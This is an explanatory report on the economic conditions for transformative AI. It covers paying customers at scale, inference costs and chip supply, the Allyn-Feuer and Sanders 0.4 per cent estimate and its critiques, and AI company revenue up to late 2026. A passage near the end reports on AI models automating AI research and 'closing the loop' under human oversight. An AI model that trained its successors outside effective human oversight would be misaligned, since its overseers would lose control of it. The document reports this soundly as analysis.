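# Economic conditions for transformative AI: paying customers at scale and cheap computing beyond Nvidia

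## The two conditions and the terms needed to discuss them

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. AI models run on expensive chips, in large buildings that use a lot of electricity, and somebody has to pay for these for as long as the models run. Discussions of whether and when transformative AI will arrive tend to focus on what models can do, but many arguments about AI's economic future depend on two conditions that are not always stated: paying customers at scale and cheap computing beyond Nvidia.

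One condition is that customers pay enough to sustain very large deployments. Investors can cover the cost for some years in the hope of later revenue, but eventually people and companies must buy enough AI work to pay for the chips, buildings and electricity, and to replace the chips as they age.

The other condition is that running powerful models becomes cheap enough for wide use. One way to lower the cost is to buy chips from suppliers other than Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips. Nvidia's own chips can also do more work per dollar with each generation, and engineers can reduce the computing a model needs. The claim that AI needs cheap computing is therefore weaker than the claim that it needs cheap computing from Nvidia's rivals.

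Price links the two conditions. Economists describe this link with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. If customers use 1.5 per cent more AI after a one per cent price cut, the elasticity is 1.5 and their total spending rises. At an elasticity of 0.5, they still use more AI but spend less on it.

### Transformative AI and economic takeoff

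The usual definition of transformative AI goes back to Holden Karnofsky, who described it in 2016 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy as AI that brings on a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Transformative AI*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum by plex, Yaakov T and Worley, explains that the term refers to effects, whereas "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" refer to abilities. A system could have the abilities without the effects, for instance because it cost too much to run widely.

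Economists have adopted the term. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists nine "grand challenges" for economists, including growth, income distribution and safety risks. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek say they asked contributors to a volume of conference papers to take the technology as given and work out what follows. They describe it as a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic. The phrase refers to millions of systems at or above the level of the brightest people, each working 10 to 100 times faster, but does not specify what those systems cost.

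"Transformative AI" is also used in a stricter sense. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes systems advancing towards mastery of all the cognitive work humans can do, including tasks that do not exist yet. Some arguments, including those that estimate the probability of AI ever becoming cheap enough, go further and require AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. That version makes low cost part of the meaning of "transformative", whereas under the looser definition, whether low cost is needed has to be argued.

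Economic takeoff is a lasting rise in economic growth, far above its historical rate, caused by AI. Writers draw the line in different places:

- Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, sets the bar for "explosive growth" at more than 30 per cent a year for gross world product, the output of all countries together.
- In Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*, a research group's presentation of its model of automation, growth runs at 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 per cent a year, which means anything from 6 to 60 per cent.
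- Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, reach 15 per cent a year in the most extreme of their three scenarios, in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030.

An economy growing at 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years, at 15 per cent in five, and at 30 per cent in under three. To meet the definition, the growth must also last. Korinek and colleagues end their analysis in 2030, so it doesn't show whether the growth in their extreme scenario would continue or fade.

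### Three outcomes that are easily confused

A profitable AI industry is one in which the companies that sell chips, computing and models earn more than they spend. The evidence for this is in company accounts, which are a poor guide to how much work AI does. *AI Dark Output*, an article by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, compares two ways a company could replace a personnel service it used to buy for $10,000. It could pay an AI provider the same $10,000, or do the job itself with $10 of tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of a model. The work is identical, but the AI industry's revenue is a thousand times higher in the first case, and measured GDP falls by $9,990 in the second.

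AI spread through most of the economy is a different outcome, which depends on how many firms and workers use AI and for how much of their work. Economic historians would call such AI a general-purpose technology, which *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) defines as one that has many uses and raises productivity throughout the economy. Steam and electricity are the standard examples, and both took a long time to have their full effect. Korinek and colleagues also separate what AI can do from how widely it is used. Their model has separate numbers for the share of tasks that AI can affect, how widely people use it on those tasks, and the gain from each use. For example, AI may be able to review contracts while only some firms use it to do so.

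AI could also speed up AI research. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* describes a loop that some people expect. On a fixed stock of chips, AI systems doing research find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more of these systems, which then find further improvements. The company that built the AI is also its user, so no outside customer has to buy the research. The company still needs money for the chips, which may come from investors or from sales of other products. In principle, a developer could get far with this loop while most offices worked much as before, and AI could spread through every office without starting such a loop.

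The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues include AI speeding up research of every kind, but they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. Their finding that faster innovation adds little to growth by 2030 therefore does not measure the loop inside an AI company.

### Training, inference and tokens

Both of the main kinds of AI computation run on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are all accelerators. They do many calculations at the same time, whereas a central processor, such as the one in an office laptop, does them largely in sequence. People in the industry call computing capacity "compute" and measure it in operations, chips or money.

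Training is the computation that creates or improves a model. For example, a developer runs a large part of the written internet through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts text well. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model, such as when a lawyer asks it to check a lease and it writes an answer. Training a leading model commonly takes tens of thousands of GPUs, according to Epoch AI, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) describes training as a one-time fixed cost and inference as a continuing cost that comes with each use. The training cost is one-time only for a single model, because a developer that wants to keep up keeps training new models.

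Within limits, a developer can trade training compute for inference compute, or the reverse. It can train a small model for longer than usual, so that each answer takes less compute, or let a less trained model reason for longer before it answers. Epoch AI models output as proportional to I × T^c, where I is inference compute, T is training compute, and c measures how well training substitutes for inference. Its researchers put c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If c is exactly 1, a developer that trains with ten times the compute can get the same output from a tenth of the inference compute. A developer that expects heavy use therefore has a reason to spend more on training. The trade typically stops working beyond a few factors of ten.

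Inference is measured in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. A 750-word letter is about 1,000 tokens, so at $2 per million tokens a model could write it for a fifth of a cent. Developers count both the tokens a customer sends and those the model sends back. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) emphasises that tokens from different models are very different goods, because a token from a strong model may sell for many times the price of one from a weak model. A fall in the average price per token can therefore mean that the same quality has become cheaper, or only that customers have moved to weaker models.

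### From chip designer to customer

Chips and computing move along the supply chain from designer to customer, and money moves the other way. This account follows an Nvidia chip because that is the most common case.

Nvidia designs chips but owns no factory. It pays a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. For AI accelerators, the foundry is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan. The machines TSMC uses to print the finest circuits come from ASML, a Dutch company that is their only supplier. An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked memory that sits beside the chip. Its speed often limits how fast a model can generate text. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory. Packaging then joins the chip and memory into one part. Epoch AI tracks how much of the world's supply of foundry wafers, packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory each chip designer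 uses.

Nvidia sells the finished chip to a server maker, which installs it in a computer and sells the computer to a data-centre owner. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) illustrates these steps with invented prices. A designer like Nvidia pays its contractors $10,000 to make a chip, the server maker pays the designer $40,000 for it, and the data-centre owner pays the server maker $50,000. The designer keeps $30,000 of that final price.

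The largest data-centre owners are the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that run very large cloud data centres and rent out computing. Smaller firms, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, rent out computing only for AI. Both add buildings, power, cooling and networking to the chips, and charge model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic to use them. The developers pay for both training and inference, and charge customers either a monthly subscription or a price per token. Often there is another company between the developer and the end user. For example, a maker of legal software buys tokens from a developer, uses them in its product and bills law firms for it.

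*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) divides the industry into five layers (computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications) and finds that the biggest American and Chinese firms operate in most or all of them. Google, for example, designs its own accelerators, runs them in its own data centres, and trains and sells its own models on them. It does not buy from or sell to outsiders between those stages, so there is no market price to indicate what the computing cost.

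Suppliers also fund some of their own customers. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* describes a typical arrangement in which a hyperscaler invests in a model developer and the developer agrees to train and run its models in the hyperscaler's data centres. Part of the investment then returns to the hyperscaler as revenue. Amazon and Anthropic have such a partnership, and Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave, which buys its chips. These sales are real, but they are not evidence that anyone outside the industry is paying for AI, as the condition about customers requires.

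### Gross margin, run rate and total cost of ownership

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what a company sold. In Epoch AI's hypothetical example, the designer keeps $30,000 of each $40,000 sale, a gross margin of 75 per cent. Gross margin does not subtract spending on research, marketing or interest. Model developers usually count training costs as research, so a developer can earn a good gross margin on every token and still lose money over the year.

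Run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that took in $10 million in June has a run rate of $120 million, even if it earned far less over the preceding twelve months. For a fast-growing company, run rate is more current than the past year's revenue but easier to inflate. Standard accounting rules don't include it, and some firms scale up recent bookings while most scale up recent revenue, according to *Anthropic's S-1 reconstructed from the record*, an Augment Pulse newsletter article about Anthropic's share offering.

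Total cost of ownership is the full cost of a chip over its working life, including the purchase, its share of the data centre, power, networking and financing. If a chip costs $50,000 to buy and the other items come to $38,000 over five years, its total cost of ownership is $88,000, or about $2 an hour. If the chip is idle half the time, each hour of use costs about $4.

Performance per dollar is the number of tokens a chip produces divided by this cost, and it is the fairest basis for comparing rival chips. A chip that costs $2 an hour and generates 10 million tokens an hour delivers 5 million tokens per dollar. The figure means little without a stated response speed, because an operator can usually get more tokens out of a chip by serving more people at once, which makes each of them wait longer. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) analyzes this tradeoff between speed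 and cost per token in detail.

### Why serving one more customer costs money

Ordinary software is expensive to write but almost free to copy. *Is zero-marginal-cost tech no more?*, an article from the financial news outlet Blockworks, compares a cinema with Netflix. A cinema fills up at around 200 seats and needs another hall to sell more tickets, whereas Netflix can send a film to its millionth viewer at basically the same operating cost as to its first. Investors prize such businesses because nearly all the revenue from an additional customer is profit.

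An AI model computes each answer afresh, unlike a film, which is made once and then copied. Each computation occupies an accelerator that could have been serving someone else. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* explains that the cost of one further token depends on chip time, memory bandwidth and energy. This cost falls when an operator keeps its chips busy and handles many requests together, so an extra question in a quiet hour adds little to the operator's costs. Once the chips are full, serving more customers requires more chips. The operator cannot store tokens for later sale, since a model generates them only as someone uses it. It therefore needs enough capacity for the busiest hours, and the price of the tokens it sells has to cover the cost of chips that sit idle the rest of the time.

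How much this matters depends on how many tokens a job uses. On the chip from the earlier example, at 5 million tokens per dollar, a short exchange of 1,000 tokens costs a fiftieth of a cent, so a company could give millions of them away. An AI agent that works through a large software project, reading files and correcting its own mistakes, might use 5 million tokens and cost a dollar. An office that runs a thousand such jobs a day needs $1,000 worth of chip time every day, and a second office running as many needs another $1,000 worth. Under a flat monthly subscription, the heaviest users can cost more to serve than they pay, which is rarely a problem for companies that sell conventional software such as word processors.

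## Why cheap, mass-produced AI is said to be necessary

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) argues that AI will transform the economy only if it is both cheap and available in enormous quantities, and puts the probability of this happening by 2043 at 0.4 per cent. Both authors worked in AI when they wrote it. Ted Sanders, who has a doctorate in applied physics, was an engineer at OpenAI, and Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. They entered the essay in an Open Philanthropy contest on the future of AI, whose judges gave estimates of about 10 to 45 per cent.

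The contest used the strict sense of transformative AI, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders add that such AI must be in use on a large scale by the deadline. They take "human cost" to mean $25 an hour, which must cover inference, a share of the training cost and, for physical jobs, a robot. About 90 per cent of the world's workers earn less than that, so the threshold is generous.

A lot of impressive technology would still fail this test. AI that wrote best-selling books and well-cited scientific papers would fail if it took too much computing to run, and so would robots that could do most manual jobs but cost more than low-paid workers. The argument's main claim is that making AI cheap enough is hard. The authors allow an exception for a single feat, such as designing a lethal virus, which could change the world at any price because someone has to do it only once. They set that case aside and ask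 about AI that does ordinary work in bulk.

### Ten steps to 0.4 per cent

The essay lists ten things that must all happen by 2043. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Inference costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
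| Industry massively expands chip and power production | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The second step covers skills that people learn over years of practice and feedback. An AI that appears in 2038 would have only a few years to learn them all. The figure for war mostly reflects the danger that China invades Taiwan, where TSMC has its main factories. The paper gives a 40 per cent chance of a severe war, and a 75 per cent chance that such a war would delay transformative AI past the deadline.

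The third and fifth steps are the economic ones. Treating cheap inference as certain would raise the result from 0.4 to 2.5 per cent, and treating enough chips and power as certain would raise it to 0.9 per cent. If both were certain, the other eight steps would multiply to about 5.4 per cent, nearly 14 times the original result but still below the judges' range. Getting well inside that range requires treating the two software steps as certain too, which gives 23 per cent.

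### Where the 16 per cent comes from

The calculation starts from the human brain, the only known example of a system that can do all human work. Ajeya Cotra, who studied the question for Open Philanthropy, counted about 10^15 synapses (the connections between nerve cells), each firing about once a second. She treated each firing as one arithmetic operation and arrived at 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think this is far too low, for two reasons:

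- A nerve cell is more complicated than the "neurons" in AI models. In one experiment that they cite, researchers needed an artificial network of about 1,000 such units to imitate a single cell from the brain's cortex. This adds a factor of about 1,000.
- A cell also computes when it decides not to fire. It can fire about 100 times a second, so they count 100 decisions a second instead of one firing. This adds a factor of about 100.

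By this estimate, matching a brain takes 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the leading accelerator in 2023, delivered about 10^15 useful operations per second, at an optimistic rent of $2.50 an hour. Matching a brain would therefore take 100,000 to a million H100s and cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour. To reach $25 an hour and leave room for the cost of training and robots, the cost has to fall by a factor of about 100,000.

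Better hardware can supply only part of that. Operations per dollar had been growing by about 27 per cent a year. The authors allow 15 years of this growth, followed by five years to build the factories, and get a gain of about 38 times, less than two orders of magnitude. Even free chips would not be enough, because a million H100s would use about $100,000 worth of electricity every hour. The authors are more than 99 per cent sure that if AI reaches human cost by 2043, the reason will be models that need far less computation than a brain.

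They don't claim to know how much computation such models will need. They divide the possibilities into ten equally likely bands, from less than a hundred-thousandth of a brain to more than 100,000 brains. They then combine these bands with their forecast for hardware:

- With a tenfold hardware gain (50 per cent likely), only the lowest band is cheap enough.
- With a hundredfold gain (40 per cent), the lowest two are.
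- With a thousandfold gain (6 per cent), the lowest three are.
- With a ten-thousandfold gain (2 per cent), the lowest four are.

The sum is 0.50 × 10% + 0.40 × 20% + 0.06 × 30% + 0.02 × 40%, or 15.6 per cent, rounded to 16. In each case the next band up costs almost exactly $25 an hour and counts as a failure. Counting it as a success would raise the total to about a quarter, which shows how rough the figure is. Leaving it out is still reasonable, because spending $25 an hour on inference leaves nothing for training or robots.

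On this account, a cheaper chip supplier matters very little, because a rival to Nvidia that halved the cost of computing would provide about 0.3 of the five orders of magnitude.

### Chips and power for a tenth of the world's work

Transforming the economy takes a great many AI workers, even if each one is cheap. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders ask what would be needed for AI to do a tenth of the world's paid work, about a trillion hours a year. They assume the cost step has succeeded and that chips are 100 times better than the H100 in both cost and energy use.

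They count chips in wafers, the silicon discs on which foundries make them, with about 50 accelerators to a wafer. Inference for a tenth of all work would need 300,000 to 30 million wafers and 30 to 3,000 gigawatts of power. Training could take from 20,000 to a billion wafers. For comparison, they estimate that the world produced about two million of the most advanced wafers in 2022, and that total electricity generation in the United States averages about 500 gigawatts.

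The 46 per cent is an average over seven scenarios, which they treat as equally likely. If the world needs 100,000 wafers or fewer, they are 98 per cent sure that industry can supply both the chips and the power. They are 86 per cent sure at a million wafers, 34 per cent at ten million and 3 per cent at 100 million, and the probability is close to zero in the two largest scenarios. Inference never needs as many as 100 million wafers in their estimates, so the three worst scenarios come entirely from the upper estimates for training. Without those three, the average would be 79 per cent. The estimate for this step therefore depends mainly on how much computation training will take, and less on what serving customers will require.

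At this scale, customers would also have to pay about $20 trillion a year, a tenth of the $200 trillion or so that the authors expect for world output in 2042. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of Anthropic's share prospectus, puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. Four such quarters would come to about $67 billion, roughly a three-hundredth of the $20 trillion.

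### Objections to the calculation

Critics have said that the steps are correlated. If a company can sell an AI's work for less than a person's wage, for instance, investors will be keen to pay for chip factories. But each probability already assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so multiplying them is valid however strongly the steps are linked. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that their 46 per cent figure would be much lower in a world without cheap AI.

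The difficulty is imagining the world that each step assumes. The paper mentions the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of the Republican nomination by assuming he faced six hurdles with even odds at each. A candidate who has cleared five hurdles probably has better than even odds at the sixth. Some of the ten probabilities seem to have the same fault. The one for depressions is based on American history, which has had about one technology-slowing depression in 200 years, but the step assumes an economy in which AI is close to doing nearly all work. The chip that is 100 times better than the H100 is also not far beyond what the ordinary trend would deliver, so AI seems to have done little to improve it. Sanders has replied that an AI cannot help build the chips on which its own training depends. That is right, but weaker, earlier systems can help.

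Another complaint is that multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes the result too low, a mistake that some forecasters call the multiple-stage fallacy. Better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips, and more capable AI can work with clumsier robots. Transformative AI may therefore depend on the combined strength of these factors, rather than on each one reaching a set level. For example, suppose five independent quantities are each equally likely to be above or below average. Their sum is above its own average about half the time, but all five are above average only once in 32. The paper does allow for trade-offs within the two economic steps by averaging over a range of needs. However, it includes separate steps for war, pandemics and depressions that can only lower the result, and no steps that can raise it, even though a war, for example, might lead governments to spend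 more on AI.

In their defence, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders get 41 per cent when they apply the same method to the year 2100. This shows that the method can produce a high number, but it is weaker evidence that the number for 2043 is unbiased. By 2100 most of the steps are close to certain, so multiplying their probabilities introduces little bias.

The brain estimate has attracted the most criticism, and it is at the top of the range. Joe Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy, compared several methods and found values from 10^15 to 10^21. Sanders has said that he could accept a somewhat lower figure, and that each order of magnitude lower would add about ten percentage points to the probability of the cost step. Using Cotra's figure, which is five orders of magnitude lower, and keeping everything else the same would raise that probability to about 66 per cent, but the final probability only to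 1.6 per cent. The number of steps and the doubts about software, robots and politics therefore do more to keep the final probability low than the brain estimate does.

The ten steps may also leave out some paths, such as a new kind of computer. The authors estimate a 20 per cent chance of a device better than the silicon transistor by about 2035, a 5 per cent chance that such a device would be more than ten times better, and a 30 per cent chance that industry could then scale it up in time. Multiplied together, these give a 0.3 per cent chance. The history of chip technology supports their low estimate, since most of the major transistor improvements they list took between 18 and 40 years to get from prototype to mass production.

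The more serious alternative is that AI speeds up research enough to complete the remaining steps while it is still too expensive for most jobs. The authors respond with two historical examples. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine coal for steam engines, and computers have long helped to design computers, but neither feedback loop led to runaway growth. They also argue that research is limited by money rather than talent, since millions of clever people could work on AI and nobody hires them. Much depends on whether that remains true when a laboratory can copy a good researcher at will, and laboratories have since provided some evidence on this.

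### What an hour of AI work costs

An AI agent's hourly cost has to be calculated from the tasks it completes, because it isn't paid by the hour. The cost of a completed task is the cost of one attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed, plus the cost of checking the result. Dividing that by the hours a skilled person would have needed gives the cost per human hour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programming job would take a person eight hours, and an agent uses 5 million tokens on each attempt at $10 per million. Each attempt costs $50. If half the attempts succeed, a finished job costs $100, or $12.50 per human hour. If a programmer then spends an hour checking it, at $80, the total rises to $180, or $22.50 per human hour. That is just under the threshold, and nearly half of it is the programmer's wage.

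The brain estimate can also be checked against real systems. Thirty H100s are roughly enough to run one copy of a leading model. Together they provide about 3 × 10^16 operations per second, 3,000 to 30,000 times less than the estimate for a brain. At $2.50 an hour each, they cost $75 an hour. One copy usually serves many users at once, so with 50 users the cost would be $1.50 an hour per user.

Such a copy can do a good deal of skilled work, though it does not equal a person at every job. Fortune (2026) reported in June that, by Anthropic's account, its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged, and its engineers shipped roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. These figures measure volume, not cost, and a developer pays the cost of its computing rather than the market price. Still, they suggest that the price of running a model is no longer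 the obstacle, at least for programming. The $250,000 an hour that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated for 2023 has proved a very poor guide to this kind of work.

But the strict definition covers nearly all work, and much of that is physical, which requires robots as well as cheap tokens. If $10 of the $25 an hour goes to the robot, and a robot lasts 20,000 hours, it can cost at most $200,000. The authors thought this possible because Tesla was hoping for a price of $20,000. But they also calculated that doing a tenth of the world's work would take about 40 million new robots a year.

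### The wider case for doubt

Ramani, a journalist at *The Economist*, and Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, gave broader reasons for scepticism in a 2023 essay. They first point out that mechanised farming, steam, electricity and computers all changed the world, but trend growth in output per person in the richest economies has never exceeded 3 per cent a year. They expect AI to matter about as much as these technologies did, and ask for strong evidence before anyone predicts more.

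Their core argument uses economist William Baumol's idea that the parts of an economy which improve slowest hold back the rest. They imagine an economy that produces only articles and buildings, where AI makes writing 100 times faster but doesn't speed up construction. If people want the two in fixed proportions, and each used to take half of all working time, an hour's work now takes 0.505 hours. Total output roughly doubles, and it would exactly double if writing took no time at all. The same holds for research. If an experiment involves both reading papers and moving fluids between test tubes, the scientist still has to move the fluids even if an AI reads the papers instantly.

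Ramani and Wang then name things that AI may be slow to improve. Robots lagged far behind language models, and a lot of expert knowledge has never been written down. Rules and habits also prevent the use of technology that already works. For example, London Underground drivers earn close to twice the national median, although technology that could replace at least part of their work has existed for decades. Housing, energy, transport and healthcare, where regulation and physical work are both important, make up over a third of the American economy. People may also keep paying extra for things because a human made them.

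Some of their technical evidence is outdated. They quoted a judgement that training with ten times more computing would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and was not practical. By October 2026, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic alone had promised to buy roughly $800 billion worth of computing. But the economic argument does not depend on that judgement, and the argument is still a good reason to doubt that better models will automatically bring faster growth.

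The best reply is probably Davidson's report on explosive growth, which Ramani and Wang themselves call the best countercase. A bottleneck holds back growth only while there is some essential task that AI cannot do. If AI and robots could do every task, including research, an economy could use its profits to build more workers. Those workers would produce more output and ideas, which would allow the economy to build still more workers. No earlier technology allowed this, because people cannot be manufactured. Ramani and Wang accept that some growth models predict acceleration in this case. The disagreement is over whether AI will become able to do the last few essential tasks, and how soon.

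Even a bottlenecked economy could grow unusually fast for a while. If the doubling in the example took ten years, growth would be about 7 per cent a year, more than twice the historical maximum. Growth would then slow again, so this would not be an economic takeoff.

### Transformation without mass customers

The most common response Ramani and Wang heard was that AI would soon automate AI research and then solve the other problems. They call this a narrow path, because most of their hurdles also apply to AI research. Their reply is only partly convincing, because most AI research happens on computers, gives quick feedback and needs no robots, so it avoids several of the hurdles. The AI also doesn't have to cost $25 an hour or less, since a laboratory may be willing to pay ten times as much for good research. In the calculation above, a limit of $250 an hour raises the estimate for the cost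 step from 16 to about 26 per cent.

Anthropic has published the most about how far this has gone. *When AI builds itself* divides the company's history into stages. In the current stage, agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the next, which it calls "closing the loop" and does not date, agents could build and train models themselves. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, and people supervised the work.

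The bottleneck argument implies that if the work Claude led took no time and the other 74 per cent went on at its old speed, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. If programming were half of research and became eight times faster, research would be about 1.8 times as fast. These gains would be useful but not explosive. The steep rise since February is more striking than the level, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, expects it to continue. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he sees a better than 60 per cent chance that a model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028.

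Closing the loop is central to Anthropic's share prospectus. Mowshowitz reads it as the company's core business plan, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic amended the prospectus on 2 November, and the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) translated some of the new passages. In these, Anthropic admits that it has previously failed to notice a large speed-up in its own research in time. It says it may soon reach the level of AI-driven acceleration that its safety policy defines as a threshold, based on internal measurements and what it expects of its next models. It also says that no existing model has crossed that threshold, and that it does not intend to let Claude develop frontier models without effective human oversight. IT之家 points out that sceptics can read such statements as promotion, since a prospectus is also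 meant to sell shares.

Using AI inside a laboratory could thus speed up AI research, one of the three outcomes, as long as someone pays for the chips. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion in hand, about a sixth of its computing commitments, so the rest has to come from customers or further investors. If labour in the laboratory became nearly free, chips for experiments would become the next bottleneck, and spending on them would probably grow. Faster research would help AI spread through the economy only indirectly, by producing models that are cheap enough.

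Governments could pay instead. They have financed large technical projects that had no customers. In recent dollars, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the Manhattan Project at about $24 billion and the Apollo moon programme at about $260 billion. Anthropic's commitments alone are three times the cost of Apollo. A rich country that saw AI as a matter of national security could perhaps afford this, and would get faster AI research and AI for its own armed forces and offices. The companies that supplied it could make good profits, much as arms manufacturers do. But a government could hardly pay $20 trillion a year for AI to do a tenth of the world's work, so AI's spread through the private economy would still depend on private buyers.

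Profits from existing businesses are a third source of money. A company such as Google can pay for AI research out of its other income and use the results in its own products and offices without selling AI to anyone. This could speed up AI research and change how a few very large firms work. It would not by itself make AI a profitable industry, because the profits come from other businesses, and the funding lasts only as long as the owners are patient. Google's parent, Alphabet, had $125 billion in cash in late 2022, but it had already brought in outside investors for its self-driving car company, Waymo. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this as a sign that Alphabet doubted the return.

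A developer with very capable AI might also stop selling it and use it to make its own drugs or software. AI could then affect much of the economy even if few people bought it directly. The developer would still need paying customers for the drugs and software.

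## Who pays for AI, and how spending responds to price

### Revenue up to December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic take most of the money that customers spend on leading AI models. Their combined run rate was $105 billion in August 2026, fifty times its level at the start of 2024, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026). The article also cites an estimate of about $175 billion in June for all generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code). That estimate avoids double-counting money that passes from one AI company to another.

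| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | – | – | $2.1 billion |
| Start of 2025 | $1 billion | $5.5 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Start of 2026 | $9 billion | $21 billion | $30 billion |
| August 2026 | $65 billion | $40 billion | $105 billion |
| October and November 2026 | $80 billion | $50 billion | $130 billion |

The first four rows come from You and Bye, except that OpenAI's figures for 2025 and 2026 are what remains after subtracting Anthropic's. In the last row, Anthropic's figure is an estimate for the end of October from *Anthropic*, a company profile by Sacra, which researches private companies. OpenAI's figure is for the end of November and comes from *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), which takes it from a Wall Street Journal report with anonymous sources.

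Combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then grew 3.5-fold by August 2026. Very few technology companies with sales above $1 billion have ever doubled them in a year. But growth has slowed sharply. Revenue rose from $105 billion to $130 billion in about three months, which would multiply it by 2.3 over a year, compared with 7.5 at the pace earlier in 2026.

Anthropic's accounts also show the slowdown. Its revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, slightly more than the preliminary $16.8 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that quarterly growth fell from 144 to 47 per cent. Revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, had already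 noted the smaller increase from the preliminary figures, and argued that sales had barely grown between July and September.

The monthly figures roughly support Blodget. A run rate of $65 billion in July means sales of about $5.4 billion that month, which leaves $11.5 billion for August and September together. This implies that sales grew about 4 per cent a month, down from about 33 per cent a month between January and July, and that the run rate in September was about $71 billion. If Sacra's estimate of $80 billion for October is right, growth recovered to about 13 per cent that month. Growth from July to October then averaged about 7 per cent a month, which would still more than double revenue in a year.

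OpenAI's figures are harder to establish. At the end of September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing people familiar with the company's finances, that its run rate was close to $70 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* then put actual sales for the quarter at $10 billion, up by nearly 50 per cent. Four such quarters make $40 billion, which fits a run rate of about $50 billion by the end of September but hardly one of $70 billion. The later reports use the lower figure. Two months later, the run rate was still about $50 billion, around 20 per cent below the company's own plan.

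### What each company counts as revenue

Part of OpenAI's run rate is a forecast. The company adds its income from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its models over a year, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. If a few large customers run an unusually big project in one month, the company assumes in its projection that they will keep doing so.

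The two companies also treat sales through the hyperscalers' clouds differently. When a business buys Claude through Amazon, Anthropic is the legal seller, so it counts the full price as revenue and the cloud's share as a cost. OpenAI counts only the part it receives. If a customer paid $100 and the cloud kept $20, Anthropic would report revenue of $100 and OpenAI would report $80, although each would have $80 left. Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag*, explain that Amazon charges Anthropic both a fee for computing and a share of the sale.

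The choice of method matters because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). If the cloud companies kept 20 per cent of those sales, OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's revenue by about 10 per cent. But the method cannot explain the whole gap between the companies. The cloud companies would have to keep more than 80 per cent of the sales made through them to reduce Anthropic's third-quarter revenue from $17 billion to OpenAI's $10 billion. Anthropic almost certainly sold more than OpenAI that quarter, though by less than the published difference.

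### Businesses, consumers and coding agents

Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much its customers use its models. In the first nine months of 2026, usage fees came to $26.3 billion, or 79 per cent of revenue, and subscriptions made up the rest. Companies buy some of those subscriptions, so consumers account for less than 21 per cent of revenue.

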